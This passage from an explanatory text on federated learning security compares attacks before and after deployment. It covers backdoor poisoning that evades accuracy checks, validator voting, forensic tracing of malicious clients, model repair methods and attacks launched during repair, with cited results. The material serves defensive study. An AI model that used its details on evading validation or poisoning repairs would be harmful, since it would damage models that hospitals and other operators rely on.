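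"White-box" has more than one meaning. Vassilev and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the whole system, including the training data. They call an attacker "gray-box" if they know, for example, the parameters but not the data. By that definition, a hospital that knows the parameters but has only its own scans is a gray-box attacker. A threat model is clearer if it states which version of the parameters the attacker has, whose data they can see and whether they know the server's defences.

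## Why the timing matters, and objections to the claim

Dividing attacks at deployment is useful only if it changes what a defender should do. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. A change made before release reaches every client, while an attack after release reaches only the inputs or records the attacker chooses.
2. The defender sees different things in the two periods. During training the server sees the updates or their sum, but after release it often sees nothing of what happens on a client's device.
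3. An operator can hold back a flawed model before release, but cannot recall parameters it has already handed out.
4. Each period therefore needs its own defences, and passing a check in one says little about the other.

### How many people an attack reaches

If eight hospitals install the same poisoned model, all eight have the same flaw. By contrast, an altered scan produces one wrong diagnosis, and a membership inference attack reveals something about one patient.

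However, the same change can work on many inputs. In the earlier spam example, the attacker's change lowers any message's score by 1.2, so every spam message that scored up to 1.2 gets through. A spammer could publish the change for others to use against everyone who has the filter.

But someone still has to alter each message, and the filter treats unaltered messages as before. A poisoned filter can block an honest customer's ordinary email without the attacker doing anything further.

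Poisoning does not always harm many people. A backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern may reach every client, but it harms only those whose inputs the attacker can mark. A published trick that defeats a spam filter could easily affect more people than a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase. The timing of an attack therefore indicates how many copies of the model contain the flaw, but not how many people the attack will harm.

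### What the defender can see

Defenders do not always see more during training than after release. With secure aggregation, the operator sees only sums of clients' updates. If it later hosts the model as a service, it sees every query, so it may know more about users than it knew about clients during training.

Defenders have different evidence before and after deployment. During training, they have the updates, which show what each client contributed, but they have to search them for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. After deployment, they can see the model's errors, and someone may find an input that sets off the backdoor, but by then the updates may be gone. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for tracing poisoning in federated learning typically assume that someone stored gradient information during training.

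### What validation before release catches and misses

An ordinary accuracy test catches general damage, but backdoors are much harder to catch. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested several backdoor attacks in which 20% of clients were malicious. The table shows the results of one attack with plain averaging.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, backdoored model | Backdoor success |
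|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0% | 88.9% | 94.1% |
| MNIST | 96.0% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 66.0% | 68.7% | 100% |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs) | 51.7% | 48.8% | 100% |

On two of the five datasets, the backdoored model was more accurate than the clean one, so an operator who compared only accuracy would have released the backdoored model.

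A larger test set may not help if the trigger is rare. If a trigger phrase occurs in one input per million, a test set of 10,000 ordinary examples has about a 99% chance of missing it. A live test on millions of phones would probably contain it, but a few strange suggestions would hardly change the average typing speed.

Validators can instead look for a backdoor's side effects. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients tested each new aggregate model on their own data. Each client measured how the errors for every class had changed since the previous model, and voted to reject the new model if the change was unusual compared with those in recent rounds. If enough clients voted to reject it, the server kept the previous model. The method needs only the aggregate model, so it works with secure aggregation.

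Suppose five of ten validators' votes are enough to reject a model, and three of the validators are malicious. If those three always vote to accept a poisoned model, five of the seven honest validators must notice the problem. If the three vote to reject a good model, two mistaken honest votes are enough to block it.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. When validators used 20 rounds of history, they caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. The server also caught every attack when it tested alone, but it rejected 11% to 19% of clean models.

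Detection depended heavily on how much history the validators had. On FEMNIST, they missed every attack with 10 rounds of history and caught every attack with 20. On CIFAR-10, they missed between 20% and 60% of attacks with 30 rounds, depending on how the researchers divided the data between the clients and the server. An operator would have to choose how much history to use without knowing what the attack will look like.

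These attacks were also abrupt, with one client replacing the model in a single round. A gradual attack changes the model less each round, so it might not stand out from normal training. The check also sends each validator 21 earlier models along with the new one, which gives malicious validators some of the training history they could use for privacy attacks.

### Tracing the attack from one wrong answer

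Jia and colleagues also studied what to do after validation fails. They assume that a poisoned model is in use and someone has found an input that it misclassifies because of the attack. Their method, FLForensics, uses records from training to identify the malicious clients.

By default, the server saves the model and all the clients' updates every ten rounds. It later gives each client i an influence score:

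s_i = −Σ α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_t^i

Here x is the misclassified input, y is the wrong label, and ℓ is the loss. The sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part, where w_t is the model, g_t^i is the client's update, and α_t is the learning rate. The score estimates how much the client's updates lowered the loss on the wrong label, and a lower loss makes the model more likely to predict that label.

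In the example with three clients, the updates were +0.3 for A, −0.1 for B and +0.4 for C. Suppose the gradient is −2, so raising the parameter makes the wrong answer more likely. With α = 1, A scores 0.6, B scores −0.2 and C scores 0.8, so A and C are both suspects.

But C may be honest. If the wrong label is "bird" and C has many photographs of birds, its updates make the model more likely to output "bird" for any input. The server therefore calculates a second score with the same label and a random input. If C scores 0.9 on this and A scores 0.1, C's influence is general, while A's is specific to the misclassified input. FLForensics groups clients with similar scores, then flags suspicious groups whose second score is low relative to the first, so here it would flag A.

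Jia's team tested three attacks on each of the five datasets, and FLForensics correctly classified 95% to 100% of clients as honest or malicious in all 15 cases. FLDetector, which looks for malicious clients during training, was between 0% and 96% accurate. Without the second score, FLForensics wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients under two of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

This is good evidence that defenders have different information before and after deployment. FLForensics used an example of the harm, which a defence during training would not normally have. It also needed records from training, so evidence from either period alone would not have been enough.

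### When tracing accuses the wrong clients

FLForensics needs to start with an input that activates the backdoor. It compares each suspicious group of clients with the average for all suspicious groups, and at least one group always falls at or below that average. The method can therefore flag clients as malicious even when the error has nothing to do with an attack. In one experiment where the trigger had almost no effect, it missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged ten honest ones.

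Jia and colleagues propose a preliminary check to separate backdoor errors from ordinary mistakes. It correctly identified 96% of 50 backdoor errors and 98% of 50 ordinary ones. But if users reported 1,000 errors and only ten came from a backdoor, a check with these rates would flag about ten backdoor errors and 20 ordinary mistakes for investigation. Two-thirds of the investigations would then start from an ordinary mistake.

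FLForensics also does not work on attacks that cause general damage. With backdoor attacks, it missed more malicious clients when they attacked less consistently, but those attacks also succeeded less often. In one case, it missed 35% of the malicious clients, but the backdoor worked only 20% of the time.

The method would suit the eight hospitals better than a phone network. Phones usually take part in so few rounds that most malicious phones would leave no record if the server saved only every tenth round. FLForensics worked with 10% of clients selected per round, but only when the server saved every round. Saving every update from training Google's Japanese keyboard model would take about 109 terabytes if each update had 1.4 million parameters.

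### Tracing clients without seeing their updates

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that FLForensics needs. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) offers a partial alternative for finding clients that trained on watermarked documents without permission. The server compares the summed updates from random groups that include a particular client with those from groups that do not. The other clients' contributions cancel on average, leaving a rough estimate of that client's update.

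In the main experiments, FedAttr took no more than five rounds to identify every client that had used the documents, and it flagged no other clients. However, the clients followed the training protocol, and the documents' owner knew which watermark to look for, whereas a defender tracing a backdoor may have only one strange prediction to work from. FedAttr's estimates also reveal some of the information that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

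*VeilFL* (2026) deals with anonymous clients. It links confirmed faults from the same client and lets a committee identify the client only after a set number of faults, so that someone who sends one faulty update by accident is not exposed. But the system never opens accepted updates, so it could not trace a backdoor in an update that had passed its checks.

Storing individual updates creates its own privacy risk. Jia's team acknowledges that someone who broke into the server after training could read them. The intruder could then try to reconstruct clients' data or infer whether a particular record was used in training.

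### Repairing a poisoned model

Once the operator knows which clients were malicious, it can remove them and retrain from the beginning. Returning to an earlier version of the model is simpler, but the operator may not know which round the attack began in. In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the work retraining requires of the remaining clients by using their old updates.

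The server cannot just replay those updates, because clients calculated them from models that the attack had already changed. In tests, replaying them produced models that did little better than random guessing. FedRecover instead adjusts each old update:

estimated update = old update + H × (repaired model − old model)

H estimates how the client's update changes as the model changes. In the earlier example, client A moves a tenth of the way towards 5. It sent +0.3 when the parameter was 2, but would send +0.2 if the repaired model's parameter were 3. For A, H is −0.1, so the formula gives 0.3 − 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.2 without A having to compute a new update. With a neural network, the formula only approximates the update.

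To limit errors, clients calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five rounds. They also do so whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Counting only the scheduled rounds, clients would calculate updates in about 223 of 2,000, or 11%.

In one MNIST test, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and their backdoor always worked. FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate to 1% and left an error rate of 7%, the same as full retraining, while saving clients 88% of the work. It did less well in the later test by Khan and colleagues, described above, where it fell about four percentage points short of retraining.

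The server also needs a lot of storage, which Cao and colleagues estimate at about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, using a small image classifier. The remaining clients must still be available, which is easier to arrange with hospitals than with phones.

### Newer repair methods

Two later methods reduce the storage or time needed for repair. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) presents Crab, which saves only selected information and can return to an intermediate model. *PDLRecover* (2025) extends recovery to networks without a central server.

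Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose FAUN in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*. FAUN starts from the poisoned model instead of a new one. It estimates the harmful change from the malicious clients' last ten updates and a small clean dataset, then subtracts that change over a few rounds. Honest clients then train the model further. The table shows results on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious.

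| Repair method | Accuracy after general damage | Accuracy after a backdoor | Remaining backdoor success | Time to repair general damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 seconds |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 790 seconds |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 376 seconds |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 seconds |

Zhao's team found that FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining. This is consistent with the earlier 88% saving because Zhao's team measured running time, while Cao's team counted how often clients had to work. FedRecover moves work from the clients to the server, so it may help phones with small batteries even if the whole repair takes longer.

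FAUN's results depend on the assumption that malicious clients push the model in a consistent direction. If a client planted a backdoor early and then behaved normally, its last ten updates might reveal little about the attack.

### Attacks on the repair

A repair usually involves more training, which gives any remaining malicious clients another chance to attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MNIST. After the server removed 20 malicious clients out of 100, a fifth of the remaining 80 attacked during the repair. The table shows error rates.

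| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no further attack | FedRecover, attacked during repair | Wang's defence, attacked during repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23% | 5% | 24% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 23% | 6% |

The attack cancelled nearly all the benefit of FedRecover. The defence checks whether each client's estimated updates are consistent with that client's earlier updates, and requests a real update if they are not. It resisted every attack in the experiments, but the experiments used only MNIST.

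These clients could have behaved honestly throughout the original training, so a search for malicious clients might not have found them. They attacked after the first model's release but before the repaired model's, which makes this a pre-deployment attack on the repaired model.

Clients can also misuse a system that lets them withdraw data. *FedMUA* (2025) describes malicious requests that damage the model when the server tries to make the model forget the data. A process meant to correct the model after release can therefore give attackers a new way to poison it.

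### Replacing a model and recalling its parameters

Operators can repair a model after release, which weakens the claim that release is irreversible. They can replace a backdoored model on every phone that accepts updates, and can replace a hosted model for all users at once. If the previous version predates the attack, the operator can restore it while preparing a new one. But replacing the model does not undo wrong decisions already made with it, so a hospital would also have to review the diagnoses it made using the backdoored model.

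Replacing a model does not take back copies of the old one. Honest users will normally delete the old version, but an attacker can keep it, and it may help them design altered inputs that also fool the replacement. If the old copy reveals whether a patient was in the training data, it will still do so after a better version is released.

*ZK-Trace* (2026) tests a way to trace copies of a model to the clients that received them. Tracing could help an operator identify a client that leaked its copy, and might discourage leaks if clients know about it, but it would not undo a leak.

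Withholding a model from release also has limits, because participants usually have copies from training. It prevents other people from relying on a backdoored model, but does not take the parameters away from a malicious participant. Withholding the model works better where clients only upload data, as in Google's current system.

What an operator can still do depends on the problem and on when it finds it:

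| Problem | Found before release | Found after release |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor or other poisoning | Hold the model back and repair or retrain it | Replace the model and review decisions already made |
| Weakness to altered inputs | Train the model to resist them | Replace the model, although old copies may still help attackers |
| Parameters that reveal private records | Retrain with stronger privacy protection, although participants may have copies | Limit further distribution, but existing copies still reveal the records |

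The claim about release is therefore strongest for privacy and weakest for poisoning, because an operator can correct a poisoned model's future predictions but can't take back what someone has already learned from a model's parameters.

### Whether each period needs its own defences

Operators need separate tests for the two kinds of attack. The undefended models in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues failed on nearly every altered image, even though nobody had poisoned them. A model that resists small changes to its inputs can still contain a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

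One test can sometimes reveal both kinds of problem. Testing a model on altered images is meant to find weakness to post-deployment attacks, but it would also have exposed the pre-deployment attack in which malicious clients undid adversarial training.

The periods before and after release need separate tests, but they do not always need separate defences. Adversarial training happens before release and protects the model afterwards, while differential privacy can protect information in both periods. Most defences for a model on a phone have to be in place before release, because the operator has little control over the phone afterwards.

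### Whether timing only stands in for access

Another objection is that timing is only a rough guide to what an attacker can do. If what matters is whether attackers can change training, read the parameters or submit inputs, it would be clearer to classify attacks by those abilities.

This objection is largely right about describing attackers. The hospitals could not identify the threat they face if they knew only whether it comes before or after release. A hospital technician and a clinic may both attack the finished cancer model, but only the technician can read its parameters. A contractor who mislabels scans and a government that blocks network traffic can both interfere before release, but stopping them requires very different defences.

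A description of the attacker's abilities leaves out what the defender can do. Suppose an intruder plants a backdoor through one hospital's update. The other hospitals can delay the release if they discover the backdoor the day before. If they discover it the day after, they have to replace the model in eight hospitals and check any diagnoses it has already influenced, even though the intruder's abilities are the same in both cases.

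In this case, however, the date of discovery matters, not the date of the attack. The label "pre-deployment attack" means that the hospitals had a chance to stop the backdoor before anyone used the model, but it doesn't show whether they still have that chance. An incident report should therefore record when the attack happened, when it was discovered, and what access the attacker had.

The pre-deployment label is also useful for planning, because some defences are impossible to add later. If the hospitals discover the backdoor a month after release, they can use FLForensics only if they saved the updates during training.
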